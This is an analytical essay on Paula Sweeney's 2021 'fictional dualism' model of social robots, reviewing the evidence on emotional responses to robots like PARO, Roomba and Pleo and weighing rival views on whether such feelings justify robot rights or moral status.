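# Paula Sweeney's "A fictional dualism model of social robots" (2021)

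## What problem does the paper address, and which views does it oppose?

A social robot is one that people respond to socially, for example by talking to it, naming it, comforting it, or feeling sorry for it when something goes wrong. Some of these robots are made to provide company, like the robot pets in nursing homes, but people also respond this way to robot vacuum cleaners. Philosophers have argued since the 2000s over whether people could owe anything to such machines. One argument is that if so many people mind when someone smashes a robot, perhaps their discomfort is a reason to protect robots.

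Paula Sweeney, a philosopher at the University of Aberdeen, proposes fictional dualism in *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (2021), an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. On this view, a social robot is a physical object together with a fictional character that its user projects onto it. Sweeney wants the view to explain why people react emotionally to robots and to settle how much those reactions should count in deciding what people owe robots.

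Sweeney asks whether social robots should get rights because people become emotionally attached to them. She leaves open the possibility that a future robot might earn rights by coming to think or feel. Rights differ from moral status, which is the standing of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. In the broad sense that the philosopher Tobias Flattery uses in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, rights are protections that a community gives to something, and a community can protect things that have no moral status. Sweeney opposes giving robots either rights or moral status based only on how people feel about them.

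Sweeney deliberately uses "social robot" loosely, to cover any machine that people respond to socially, even if its makers didn't intend that. The usual definition depends on design instead, as in *Social Robots and Society*, where Nyholm and colleagues (2023) define a social robot as one designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. On Sweeney's usage, the same vacuum cleaner could apparently be a social robot in one household but not in another. She concedes that this vagueness would become a problem if anyone granted rights to social robots, since a law needs to specify what it covers.

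### The evidence she starts from

Sweeney's first example is PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to stroking and to voices. Care homes use it with people who have dementia. She relies on a 2019 review by Hung, Liu and colleagues, *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, which covered 29 publications, most of them on small, exploratory studies, and included papers regardless of quality. Twenty-four reported positive outcomes, such as less agitation and more conversation. One much larger study, an Australian trial with 415 residents of 28 care facilities, compared PARO with a plush toy and found a statistically significant but modest reduction in symptoms. Some patients reacted to the seal with anger or fear, and in one study one person in ten refused to interact with it at all. A later review of care robots in general, *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*,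 in which PARO was the most frequently studied machine, also found mixed results.

This is the most systematic evidence of the four examples, and it gives decent support to the idea that affection for a robot can be useful. Sweeney also needs to show that people feel for a robot even when they know it feels nothing. The evidence supports this claim much less strongly because, as Nyholm and colleagues note, people with dementia may have trouble telling a simulation from the real thing.

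The Roomba owners are a better example in that respect. A Roomba is a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner with no face. In *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 owners by telephone or email. Twenty-one had named the machine, 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics, and three listed it as a member of the family when the researchers asked who lived in the household. Owners "worried" about a Roomba in danger and "felt sorry for" one that got stuck. One man remarked that his two Roombas ran the same or similar software, but still described them as having quite different characters, one crazy and one refined.

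Sung and colleagues recruited from an online Roomba forum and chose people whose posts already showed strong ties to the machine, so, as they acknowledge, their results may not hold for owners in general. The interviews show that such attachment happens and, in some detail, what it looks like, but not how common it is. Two of the same researchers later surveyed nearly 400 owners, some of whom also gave their Roombas names and genders, according to Georgia Tech's *Humans Form Emotional Bonds with Robots* (2008).

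The land-mine robot is a very good anecdote from a 2007 *Washington Post* article by Joel Garreau, in a passage that Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* reprints. The robot cleared mines by setting them off, losing a leg each time and carrying on with the legs it had left. When it was dragging itself forward on its last leg, the Army colonel in command stopped the test and called it "inhumane". Sweeney leaves out the reaction of Tilden, whose robot it was. He was watching the same test and was ecstatic because the robot was working splendidly. The colonel's reaction shows that a robot can move someone who has every practical reason not to be moved, but he is one unnamed officer in one newspaper report, and Tilden's reaction shows that not everyone responds this way. Still, the colonel was not a complete exception. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) describes soldiers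 in Iraq and Afghanistan giving their robots names, honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts".

The last example is a workshop that Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at MIT, ran with Hannes Gassert at the Lift conference in Geneva in 2013. Darling describes it in full in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021). About 30 people split into five groups, each with a Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur that whimpers when someone holds it by the tail. The groups named their dinosaurs and dressed them up for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes of this, and a coffee break, the organisers told them to punish the robots, then brought out a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Everybody refused. One participant took out her robot's batteries to spare it pain. A woman agreed to smash another group's Pleo to save her own, but found that she couldn't. A man took the hatchet to one only after the organisers threatened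 to destroy all five.

Darling herself says that the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, participants could see each other refusing, and the organisers had spent most of an hour encouraging the fondness they then tested. Sweeney points out that the word "kill" may also have made people more likely to treat the toy as alive.

Sweeney doesn't mention what happened next, though it fits her view well. When the organisers asked whether the law should protect robots from abuse, most participants said that would be ridiculous, even though they had just been unable to hit a toy dinosaur. Darling finds this less reassuring, because it reminded her of the early animal rights movement in the West, when people agreed that cruelty felt wrong but balked at making rules against it.

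Sweeney concludes that people can indisputably have strong emotional reactions to robots. This seems right as a claim about what people can feel, and it doesn't depend on the anecdotes. Flattery cites supporting laboratory work, including experiments in which people were more reluctant to strike or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion.

### Why empathy and not attachment

People get attached to objects and grieve over a lost wedding ring or a wrecked bicycle, but they don't propose that these objects have rights. If feelings about robots were no different, they would hardly be worth an article. Some opponents of robot rights do think they are no different. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute of one paper against robot rights, for example, compares attachment to a care robot with attachment to a nice espresso machine or an heirloom.

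Sweeney thinks this overlooks empathy. The owner of a damaged ring is sad about the ring but does not feel empathy *for* it, whereas the colonel did feel something like empathy for the machine. She sets aside robots that people own and have a history with, because the two kinds of feeling mix in those cases, and concentrates on how someone reacts to harm done to a robot that isn't theirs.

She suggests the distinction more than she argues for it, but it is sensible, and a demonstration that Darling retells from a 2011 *Radiolab* podcast illustrates it. The hosts asked six children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down. A Furby is an owl-like robot toy that says it is scared when it is turned upside down. The children held the doll until their arms got tired, at about five minutes. They put the hamster down after eight seconds on average and the Furby after about a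 minute. One child explained that he or she hadn't wanted the Furby to be scared, whereas nobody worries about scaring a ring.

Some of Sweeney's evidence seems to show attachment to robots rather than sympathy for them. She quotes the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, who felt a sharp sense of loss on parting from Kismet, a robot she had built. Much of the PARO research has the same problem, because it measures whether patients are calmer, not whether they feel for the robot seal. Sweeney's case therefore depends mainly on the colonel and the Pleo workshop, which are her least rigorous examples.

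### The rival views

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist, holds the tool view, on which robots are only objects for use and people should design and treat them that way. She accepts that a machine could matter morally, and Nyholm and colleagues list her among the writers who think that people could build conscious robots and that such robots would deserve moral consideration. She advises against building any robot to which people would have obligations. She also worries that bonds with machines will come at the expense of bonds between people. On this view, the Roomba owners' feelings are a warning, and designers should leave out the humanlike features that invite them. Sweeney agrees that robots are tools but rejects this remedy, since PARO, where it helps patients, does so because they grow fond of it.

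Darling and the philosopher Anne Gerdes take the feelings as a reason to treat robots with care, and both draw on Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work violates no duty to the dog, but still acts wrongly because cruelty to animals hardens him in his dealings with people. Flattery states the robot version in two premises. The first is that people who regularly mistreat robots that look and behave like sentient beings become more likely to mistreat humans. The second is that people ought to avoid what makes them more likely to mistreat humans. So they ought not to mistreat such robots. This is the core of the indirect harm argument, though some versions also appeal to the distress of onlookers. The first premise is a psychological claim that evidence could refute, and Sweeney attacked it at length in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot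 Rights* (2022).

In the 2021 article, Sweeney is more concerned with a shorter argument that she also finds in Darling, that people's distress when a robot is broken is a sign that they find the act morally repugnant, and that lawmakers should take this seriously. She describes the Kantian views as ones on which we have a moral duty *to* robots, even if only to protect our own humanity. This wording is a little unfair, because in Flattery's version of the argument the duty concerns robots but people owe it to one another.

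Sweeney sees a comparison with animals behind Darling's position and several others. The comparison is appealing because robots and animals can prompt similar feelings. Someone may feel the same when the Roomba jams under the sofa as they did when the gerbil got stuck in its tube, and the colonel might have felt the same about a mine-sniffing dog. In a 2018 article on why robots should not be treated like animals, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio accept that the reactions look similar but deny that this makes animals a good model for the treatment of robots, because animals suffer and robots do not.

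Sweeney builds on them by separating steps that others tend to combine. Even if the feeling is the same, it does not follow that the person who has it classes the robot with living things, since very different objects can strike us in the same way. It also does not follow that the feeling carries the same moral weight in both cases. Sweeney objects that anyone who moves from the feeling to rights assumes without argument that the moral weight is the same.

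This objection to the shorter route seems to me hard to answer, but it is weaker against the Kantian argument. Flattery replies to Johnson and Verdicchio that Kant's reason for kindness to animals was never their suffering. The Kantian argument depends on whether people bring the same habits of response to animals, robots and each other, which they could do even if robots feel nothing.

Sven Nyholm's view is also Kantian in spirit, but it is based on respect for humanity, which Kant held people must never treat merely as a means. As Sweeney reports him, Nyholm suggests that our emotional response to a robot may be evidence that it appears to us to have humanity, and that someone who values humanity should value the appearance of it too. That gives a reason not to be cruel to robots even if such cruelty never makes anyone crueller to people. But the argument doesn't easily apply to Sweeney's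 examples (a seal, a disc, an insect-like mine clearer and a dinosaur), because none of them looks human. Nyholm's practical advice is also closer to Bryson's than Sweeney's summary suggests. According to Nyholm and colleagues, he recommends not making humanoid robots unless they bring a clear and morally significant benefit, as they might in therapy.

Most philosophers think that a being has moral status because of its inner properties, such as the capacity to feel pain. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh object that nobody agrees which inner properties matter or quite what words like "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have these properties. They argue instead that moral status depends on how we relate to an entity. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh proposes that we stop demanding certain knowledge of what a robot really is, and base its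 moral status on its features as people experience them within a particular relation and the wider social structures around it. On this view, if a household comes to treat a robot as a companion, that treatment helps determine the robot's moral status.

This is the deepest disagreement in the article, because Sweeney holds that a robot's inner properties still matter. In her view, people can enjoy a robot's company without owing it anything because it has no feelings. She says this firmly but doesn't answer the argument about uncertainty that led Gunkel and Coeckelbergh to stop appealing to inner properties.

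John Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, which appeared before Sweeney's article, raises the same problem in a different way. It defends ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people widely agree has moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status. To be roughly equivalent, the robot must consistently show most of the relevant behaviour in similar circumstances. A few whimpers from a toy would presumably not be enough, though Danaher thinks the threshold may be quite low and that robots may meet it soon, if they haven't already.

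Danaher's view, unlike the relational view, is a claim about evidence. He can grant that moral status ultimately depends on the capacity to suffer. But he argues that nobody observes another's suffering directly. People infer it from behaviour, in which he includes brain activity, and if that evidence is good enough for humans and animals, it ought to be good enough for robots. He accepts the consequence that a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but has no inner experience, should be treated like a person.

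Sweeney's 2021 article does not discuss or cite Danaher. A footnote in her 2022 paper acknowledges that his view challenges common beliefs about which systems can feel pain, but she does not pursue the point. This is a real gap. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* treats ethical behaviourism, which Danaher defends, and the relational view as the two most promising attempts to give robots moral status on undemanding terms, and Sweeney addresses only the relational view. Her case also assumes that present robots feel nothing. That is very plausible for a Roomba, but Danaher's question is how she would know when it was no longer true of robots.

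Against these rivals, Sweeney wants to hold together the claims that robots are tools, that people's emotional reactions to them can be important to their usefulness, and that those reactions do not directly show that robots deserve moral consideration or rights. Bryson accepts the first claim but treats the second as a danger, while Darling, Gerdes, Nyholm and the relational theorists all treat the feelings, in different ways, as relevant to what people may do to robots. Sweeney sees practical drawbacks either way, since rights for robots could hamper their use and designs that discourage affection would make many of them pointless. The word "directly" leaves room for someone to argue that, because of these feelings, mistreating robots could harm people and robots should therefore be protected. To hold all three claims, Sweeney needs to explain what the colonel was feeling empathy for if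 the machine had no feelings to share, and she answers that it was a character he had made up.

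## What is a social robot, according to fictional dualism?

Sweeney builds her answer from the ways people engage with made-up characters. Reading a novel or watching a film is passive character engagement, because the author or screenwriter supplies the character through its actions and dialogue and the audience has little room to interpret it. A child with a teddy bear engages actively, deciding that the teddy is a good listener and is scared of the dark. Only the teddy's looks come from the toy itself. Sweeney thinks of the teddy's character as an overlay that the child projects onto the toy. The character and the toy stay entirely distinct, unlike a human playmate's mind and body, which work together.

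Social robots fall in between. Their makers supply a base for a character, sometimes without meaning to. For the Roomba and the land-mine robot, this base is little more than the ability to move on their own, while PARO's looks, feel and noises all contribute. The user then builds a character on the base, much as the child does with the teddy. Sweeney calls this character, which has wants, feelings and a mental life, a fictional overlay. She says that someone who interacts socially with a robot is interacting with an "embodied fictional character".

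When a Roomba jams under a sofa, the facts about the machine are that it was moving about by itself and now can't. Its owner adds an imagined character, perhaps a keen little worker who wants to get out and finish the floor. In the owner's imagination the sofa is frustrating that wish, so the owner feels sorry for the character. Nothing in the machine corresponds to the wish, as the owner would probably admit. Sweeney says that people can toggle between the emotional pull of the character and the knowledge that the robot is an object without feelings.

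On this account, people who seem to be treating a machine as an animal are really creating a character. Sweeney wonders in a footnote whether people do something similar to actual animals, when they invent motives for a pet that bear little resemblance to its psychology. This concession matters because if a pet can have both a fictional overlay and a mind, then finding an overlay on a robot doesn't show that the robot has no mind. Sweeney has to support that claim with what we know about the machine.

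### Pity for someone who does not exist

If pity for a Roomba is like pity for Anna Karenina, it raises an old puzzle that philosophers call the paradox of fiction. Readers pity Anna even though they know she never existed, but pity seems to require a belief that somebody is really suffering. For example, people who hear a terrible story about a stranger usually stop feeling sorry for him when they learn that the speaker made it up.

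Colin Radford, who raised the paradox of fiction in 1975, concluded that our feelings for fictional characters are incoherent. Peter Lamarque answered in 1981 that the thought of a character's suffering moves us, and that a thought can move people who don't believe it. Kendall Walton argued that the audience's "fear" and "pity" belong to a game of make-believe and are not quite the ordinary emotions. Most philosophers now think that imagination can produce genuine emotion without belief, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* covers various attempts to dissolve the paradox.

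Sweeney lists Radford's and Lamarque's papers in her bibliography but discusses neither, so she never says which solution she prefers. Something like Lamarque's would suit her best. She calls the distress that people feel at fiction "very real", which is hard to reconcile with Walton's view, and she denies that attachment to robots is irrational, which rules out Radford's.

Sweeney wasn't the first to apply the paradox of fiction to robots. Critics had accused people who love robot pets of sentimentality, meaning that they enjoy a warm feeling by deceiving themselves about its object. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, used the paradox to reply that if people can respond to fictional characters without deceiving themselves, they can respond to robot pets in the same way. Rodogno still worried that the widespread use of artificial companions might cause people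 to lose valuable forms of life that help define who they are.

Sweeney extends the comparison with fiction to machines that weren't designed as companions, and asks what it implies for rights, whereas Rodogno asked whether the owner's feelings were respectable. Her most useful addition seems to be her account of where a robot's character comes from. The comparison alone doesn't explain why the man with two near-identical Roombas saw such different characters in them, but the difference makes sense if he created both characters himself.

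Neither solution to the paradox addresses another difference between robots and literary characters. Hardly anyone who reads *Anna Karenina* thinks that Anna might be in the room, but a robot is physically present, moves and whimpers, and someone could be wrong about whether it feels anything.

### Do users know that they are pretending?

Sweeney seems to describe the user's state of mind in two ways. At the end of the article, she says that users can toggle between object and character, and "screen off" the character when they need to. Earlier, she says that people easily stop seeing the robot for what it is, and that once object and character are "intertwined" in the imagination, separating them takes some effort. The two descriptions are compatible, since people can do things that take effort, but the model then depends on users being able to make that effort.

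Many adults can clearly respond to a robot socially while knowing it is a machine. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe three Danish adults meeting Smooth, a wheeled robot that serves drinks. When it said "Cheers!" to one of them, Beth, she lifted her glass and said "Cheers" back. A moment later she talked about it to her friends in Danish while still smiling at it, which would have been very rude if Smooth were a person. Clark and Fischer also cite a study of an online forum for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. One owner cared about Aibo "as a pal", and others counted it as family, yet 75% of the postings used words like "battery", "computer" or "toy".

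These people had not forgotten what they were dealing with, but it is less clear whether they could stop responding to the character at will. In a word-teaching experiment that critics of Clark and Fischer describe, one man decided to treat a childlike robot as a machine, speaking to it in single words because he thought this would suit its learning algorithm. He did this for several sessions, but when the robot started saying "done" at the wrong moments, he found himself correcting it in full sentences, as one might correct a toddler.

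Philosophers who have since taken a similar approach to chatbots offer an account of pretence that could help Sweeney here. They point out that pretending can consist in an unreflective willingness to act as if something were true while knowing that it isn't. It needn't involve a conscious thought such as "I shall now imagine that this thing has feelings". A man who pats his Roomba is pretending in this sense, even if no story about the Roomba crosses his mind. This would explain how object and character can become intertwined without the user being confused. He knows throughout that the Roomba is a machine, but doesn't think about it until the battery dies.

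The repair is limited because it still requires people to know that the robot has no feelings. Someone who pats a Roomba as if it were alive may behave exactly like someone who thinks it is alive. If acting as if a robot had feelings were enough for pretence, nobody could be mistaken about a robot, but people can be.

Children are one hard case. Sweeney mentions in a footnote that Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, worries about the difference between playing with stuffed animals and playing with robots. A child has to imagine all of a teddy's feelings, whereas a robot behaves as if it can feel. This is an awkward point to leave in a footnote, since Sweeney's main comparison is between robot users and children with teddies. The child with the teddy is a good example of pretence because the teddy gives no evidence of a mind, but a robot that whimpers does seem to give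 such evidence, even if the evidence is misleading.

Research on pretence doesn't settle how much children understand. According to Clark and Fischer, children use dolls as props for pretend characters by the age of two, and by three or four they can step outside a game to give stage directions. But they don't tell fictional worlds apart in an adult way until seven or later, and Clark and Fischer say that how children understand robots at each age is still an open question.

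Older children can be puzzled too. In a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which Clark and Fischer discuss, 90 participants aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer explain this by an ambiguity in the name, which can refer to the character that has feelings or the artifact that can be sold. That explanation would fit Sweeney's view well, but people also sell puppies, which have feelings. A child who believed that Robovie had feelings and knew that it came from a shop could give the same two answers without pretending.

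Dementia is the more serious case because people with dementia are the main users of PARO. Some may be playing along, but others believe that the animal is alive. Redmalm and colleagues note in *Robot Dilemmas* that correcting a patient who believes this about a robot cat or dog may cause distress. Such a patient isn't toggling, and a carer who tries to make them toggle may do harm. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* presents the uncertainty as less alarming, and treats residents' emotions as a resource for dealing with ambiguity about robot animals and as part of rational conduct. That may be a sensible approach to care, but a patient who mistakenly believes the robot is alive is still not engaging in make-believe.

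Sweeney could reply that the patient's seal is still fictional because no such creature exists, but then "fictional" would only mean "untrue". She explains the emotion by comparing it to what people feel for characters in novels and films, and those audiences know that the story is fiction. A patient who strokes PARO because she thinks it is a lonely animal feels what anyone would feel for a lonely animal, so there is no paradox to solve. Rodogno's defence against the charge of self-deception is also least convincing in this case. The model fits the Roomba owners much better than it fits some of the people PARO is supposed to help.

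### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer's theory is close enough to Sweeney's to be a useful test of it, although they don't cite her. Clark, a psychologist, and Fischer, who studies how people talk to machines, ask how people can treat a robot as a social partner while knowing that it is an artifact. They argue that people take the robot as a depiction, as they do a statue or a puppet.

A depiction in their sense has three layers. Michelangelo's *David* is a large piece of marble. Part of that marble, excluding the plinth, serves as a likeness of a man. The likeness guides viewers to imagine the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. The layers correspond part by part, so a section of the marble is also a carved hand and, in the imagination, a hand of flesh. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo likewise consists of machinery, the likeness it presents, and an imagined character who enjoys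 kicking footballs.

Sweeney's model has only the object and the character. The middle layer helps explain how people know what to ignore, which she leaves vague. Beth accepted a toast from a robot with no arms because she took its speech as part of the depiction and its missing arms as irrelevant.

Clark and Fischer also doubt that engaging with an embodied fictional character is as "alien to us" as Sweeney says. People have long chatted with ventriloquists' dummies and with actors dressed as Snow White, and in those cases too the character comes into our world instead of drawing us into its own. Sweeney may have softened her view since then. In describing her later book, *Social Robots* (2023), the publisher calls attachment to robots "a natural continuation of our relationship to fiction". The Roomba is still new in one way, though, because it has no equivalent of the ventriloquist who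 supplies a dummy's wit.

Sweeney's theory and Clark and Fischer's differ most over who decides what the character is like. In *On depicting social agents* (2023), their reply to critics, Clark and Fischer insist that interpreting a depiction is two-sided. Viewers of the *David*, for example, try to see what Michelangelo meant them to see. Scolding a car that won't start is one-sided, and they don't count it as a social interaction. Much of what Sweeney calls projection looks like that scolding. She herself says that the Roomba's makers surely never intended it to become a household pet.

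Clark and Fischer confine their theory to robots that people designed for interaction, so it has little to offer on the Roomba or the land-mine robot, which Sweeney's theory handles well. Her theory handles scripted robots less well. When Smooth offers someone a drink, it begins with the words "I wonder". A programmer wrote that bit of mental life, so the user hasn't projected it. Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, complains that robots like this seem designed to misrepresent what they know and to hide their limits. He contrasts them with Chatty Cathy, a doll that speaks when a child pulls an obvious ring in its back. Carroll is criticizing Clark and Fischer, but his complaint is relevant to Sweeney's theory too. The more of the character the makers supply, the closer the user comes to passive engagement, and the more the makers share the blame if the user takes the fiction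 for fact.

Other commentators doubt that people see robots as depictions. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023) suggest that children and adults who have used virtual assistants may see social robots as real social agents that belong to a category of their own. The Robovie experiment offers some support for this. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was alive, 14% of participants said yes, 48% said no and 38% wouldn't commit to either answer. One described the robot as "half living, half not".

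Clark and Fischer reply that nobody should talk of "mere" depictions. Audiences become engrossed in King Lear, and however strongly they engage, that doesn't show they have stopped treating it as a play. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from strong feelings alone. Clark and Fischer add that if people see a robot "as" a real agent, it follows that the robot is not one. That may be so, but the commentators were talking about what people think. A duck that lands beside a decoy sees it as a real duck without recognizing it as a depiction.

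The same point counts against Sweeney, though none of these critics mentions her. She offers users two aspects to toggle between, a character with a mental life and an object without one. Someone who sincerely thinks that Robovie is half alive accepts neither. But Clark and Fischer may be right that we should expect such answers from people faced with an artifact that depicts a character, and the percentages are compatible with both readings.

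Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023), in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, raise the difficulty that if emotions towards robots were simply emotions towards fictions, they ought to be more subdued. Fear in a cinema makes people tense up, but they don't run away. Feelings towards robots, however, often lead to action. People refuse to strike robots, and soldiers have risked their lives to save them. The colonel who stopped the land-mine test is another example.

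Part of the difference may be opportunity. A cinema audience can't help the heroine, whereas anyone can lift a sofa. Clark admits to shouting "Watch out!" at characters in television crime films. But opportunity doesn't explain the behaviour of the soldiers, who had a strong reason to stay where they were. Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest two ways to repair the account. People may keep character and object apart in their thinking but not in their emotions, especially when the object is physically present. Or the sight of damage to something shaped like a body may upset people without any character being involved. Sweeney could accept both, because she says the response is only "in large part" to the character. But the first would mean that toggling changes what people think more reliably than what they feel.

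### A description or a recommendation?

Sweeney calls her view a metaphysics of social robots, which suggests a claim about what these robots are. But six residents of a care home may share one PARO and give it six different characters. If the character is literally part of the social robot, the home has six social robots in one machine, which is an odd consequence. If it isn't, the social robot is just the machine, and the theory is about the people who use it. Sweeney writes that the overlaid character becomes part of the robot "in our thinking", which favours the second reading.

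Elsewhere she seems to be giving advice. She proposes that "we conceive of them as mechanical objects with fictional overlays", partly because this lets people enjoy robots without granting them rights. A description and a piece of advice need different support. The patient who believes in the seal is a counterexample to the model if it describes what users do, but not if it is advice about how to think of robots.

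In a Japanese article on fiction and robot ethics, *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, Kusano (草野) separates the descriptive claim from the normative one more clearly. He argues that an account of robots based on Walton's make-believe, which another Japanese author had defended, is wrong as a description. He then suggests that there may still be an aesthetic norm that people *should* regard social robots as fictions. His criticism is not aimed at Sweeney, but it applies wherever she assumes that users are already engaged in fiction.

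Sweeney considers a related objection, that all these theories are only different ways of thinking about the same object, and that a way of thinking can't make a significant moral difference. She answers that in this case it can, because social robots are only beginning to enter our lives and it is arguably still up to us how to categorise them. She quotes Johnson and Verdicchio, who say that how humans think about robots "is not predetermined".

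This is a reasonable defence of the advice, but it doesn't show that the description is true. Sweeney's rivals can also use the same defence. If the category is up to us, Bryson can propose "appliance" and Coeckelbergh can propose "companion". Sweeney needs a reason to prefer "fiction", and her best one is that it allows people to be fond of a robot without believing anything false about it. That is an advantage over a view on which they have to be either cold or deluded, but only for people who can remember that the fiction is a fiction. If a resident thinks that PARO is alive, her family and carers can't adopt Sweeney's way of thinking on her behalf, even if they adopt it themselves.

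## Does the model show that empathy gives robots no claim to rights?

Sweeney argues against robot rights by comparing people's feelings about robots with their feelings about fiction. She doesn't number her premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When people feel empathy for a social robot, they feel it for a fictional character that they have projected onto the machine.
2. Empathy for a fictional character gives nobody a reason to grant rights.
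3. So empathy for a social robot gives nobody a reason to grant it rights.

The first premise doesn't cover the dementia patient who takes PARO for a live animal, and even in ordinary cases Sweeney thinks the character accounts for most of the response, not all of it. It is also unclear how much the conclusion depends on this premise. Pets can have invented characters too, but a trapped gerbil still has a claim on the child who pities it, because it can suffer. We know enough about vacuum cleaners to rule out suffering in a Roomba, which is why we can't infer from our pity that it has rights. Someone who rejected fictional dualism, and thought that people pity Roombas out of some crude reflex, could reach the same conclusion about rights.

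Sweeney supports the second premise by noting that cinema audiences weep over characters, but hardly anyone wants a law to stop screenwriters from hurting them. If the premise excludes only rights for the characters' own sake, almost everyone will accept it. If it also excludes rules that protect the audience or the public, it is much less secure. Sweeney gives a counterexample in a footnote, where she concedes that age ratings for films and video games may show some concern about how depicted violence affects children.

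Age ratings protect children, not characters, so they don't threaten the premise on its first reading. But they count against Sweeney's remark that the upset films cause does not incline people to take protective action. The equivalent for robots would be a rule about where people may smash lifelike machines, and in front of whom. Such a rule would be far from giving robots the rights of an animal, though it might just about count as a right in Flattery's broad sense.

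### James Bond and the broken robot

Sweeney admits that the comparison with fiction is awkward in one respect, because a robot is a real object that people can damage. When someone stabs James Bond in the leg, there is no real leg in the novel and only a fake wound in the film. But teenagers who pull the limbs off a social robot do break it, and a Roomba trapped in a corner may overheat, although it won't feel anxious.

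Sweeney thinks onlookers have a second reason to be upset, because people dislike seeing things destroyed. Watching windows being broken is unpleasant even when the house is due for demolition. She cites the psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues, who propose that the look and mechanics of a harmful action can repel people regardless of its outcome. If so, some of what the Pleo owners felt when they saw the hatchet may have had nothing to do with the robot dinosaur's character. Sweeney therefore needs a separate argument that this kind of revulsion doesn't justify a ban either.

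Sweeney sorts distasteful acts into three categories. Society always permits some, such as talking with one's mouth full or getting extreme tattoos. It restricts others when they go too far. Swearing is generally legal, for example, but police may caution someone who swears at people in a crowded street. Society always bans a third category, which includes public urination, soliciting and loitering. Sweeney thinks that when the law bans antisocial behaviour, it is probably because someone can make the case that the behaviour causes significant indirect harm. She doubts that anyone can make that case about smashing robots. Onlookers may feel a pang, but they shouldn't suffer lasting distress, because they can remind themselves that the robot's cries are no more a sign of pain than the cries in a play fight.

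Her examples don't fit this test very well. It is hard to say what significant indirect harm loitering does, and much of the objection to public urination is surely that people find it disgusting. If that is enough for a ban, disgust at robot torture might be enough too. Sweeney also never says which category robot-smashing belongs to, though the middle one seems natural. It could then be an offence for a man to smash his own Pleo outside a primary school but not in his garage. Flattery mentions a similar view held by Mamak, who worries about public violence towards robots but thinks the law should leave private violence alone.

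"Distaste" may also be too weak for some of these reactions. In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck described the Gamer's Dilemma, which the technology think tank IEET summarises. Players generally see nothing wrong with murdering characters in a video game, because no real person dies. Virtual child abuse has no real victim either, but most players think it is wrong. Unless they can find a relevant difference between the two, they have to change their minds about one of them.

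Luck, Montefiore and Bartel (2025), in *The Robo-Barbie Dilemma*, consider whether work on this puzzle can help with "artificial moral patients". These are things without moral status that people have successfully made to resemble beings that have it, such as sex dolls, social robots, game characters and ChatGPT. A Roomba presumably wouldn't qualify, since nobody designed it to resemble a living thing, but PARO would.

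The puzzle is a problem for Sweeney because she relies on people being relaxed about harm to fictional characters, and they aren't relaxed about all of it. If some acts towards fictional victims are wrong, a robot's character being fictional doesn't make every treatment of the robot permissible. An essay on sex robots, also from IEET, suggests that if the robot itself can't be harmed, the wrong might lie in what the act symbolises and in how the people involved might go on to treat real women.

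Neither explanation gives the robot a right, and Sweeney could accept both. In her 2022 paper she says that teaching a child to destroy all their teddies in a series of sacrificial ceremonies is legal but isn't good parenting. People can likewise condemn cruelty to robots without outlawing it. However, she also wants to deny that empathy directly shows that robots deserve moral *consideration*, which some philosophers separate from rights. *Sympathy for Dolores*, for example, rejects rights for robots but argues, from virtue and social recognition, that people should treat them as moral patients. Sweeney's comparison with fiction works better against robot rights than against a position like this.

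### Does cruelty to robots make people crueller?

The 2021 article is confusing about the indirect harm argument. In a footnote, Sweeney sets aside the Kantian argument that allowing cruelty to robots would damage society's morals. She calls it worth engaging with, but only once we understand what people's reactions to robots signify. On the next page she says that if we accept fictional dualism, "the case for significant indirect harm is lost". At face value, she has rejected the argument she had just postponed. A more charitable reading is that she means only the distress of onlookers, which she has been discussing. The article is then consistent, but it does not answer the Kantian argument.

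Sweeney takes up that argument in 2022 and concedes that fictional dualism "does not in itself determine an answer" to it. She holds that the model does give reason to doubt the comparison with domesticated animals that makes the argument look strong. The rest of her case depends on evidence about whether violence towards robots leads to violence towards people.

Darling had cited reporting laws in many American states, which recognise that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together. Sweeney replies that correlation isn't causation, since an aggressive person may hurt whoever is nearby. Extending the argument from animals to robots raises a further problem, because people believe that a dog yelps from pain but don't believe this of a machine. She also cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, in which conversational habits that children had practised with artificial agents did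 not seem to carry over to their conversations with people. A study of conversation is weak evidence about violence, but it does address the relevant question of whether the way people treat artificial agents affects the way they treat each other.

Sweeney's longest comparison is with video games. Politicians and journalists blamed first-person shooters for several American school shootings at the end of the twentieth century, in almost 200 articles by one count. Sweeney considers the causal claim hopelessly weak, and notes that many of the killers had been alienated at school and had a diagnosis of depression. She then cites research finding that adolescents who play computer games tend to be closer to their families, think better of school and use fewer drugs, and she treats it as evidence that gaming aids healthy development. As she describes them, however, these findings are also correlations,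 and perhaps contented teenagers just play more games.

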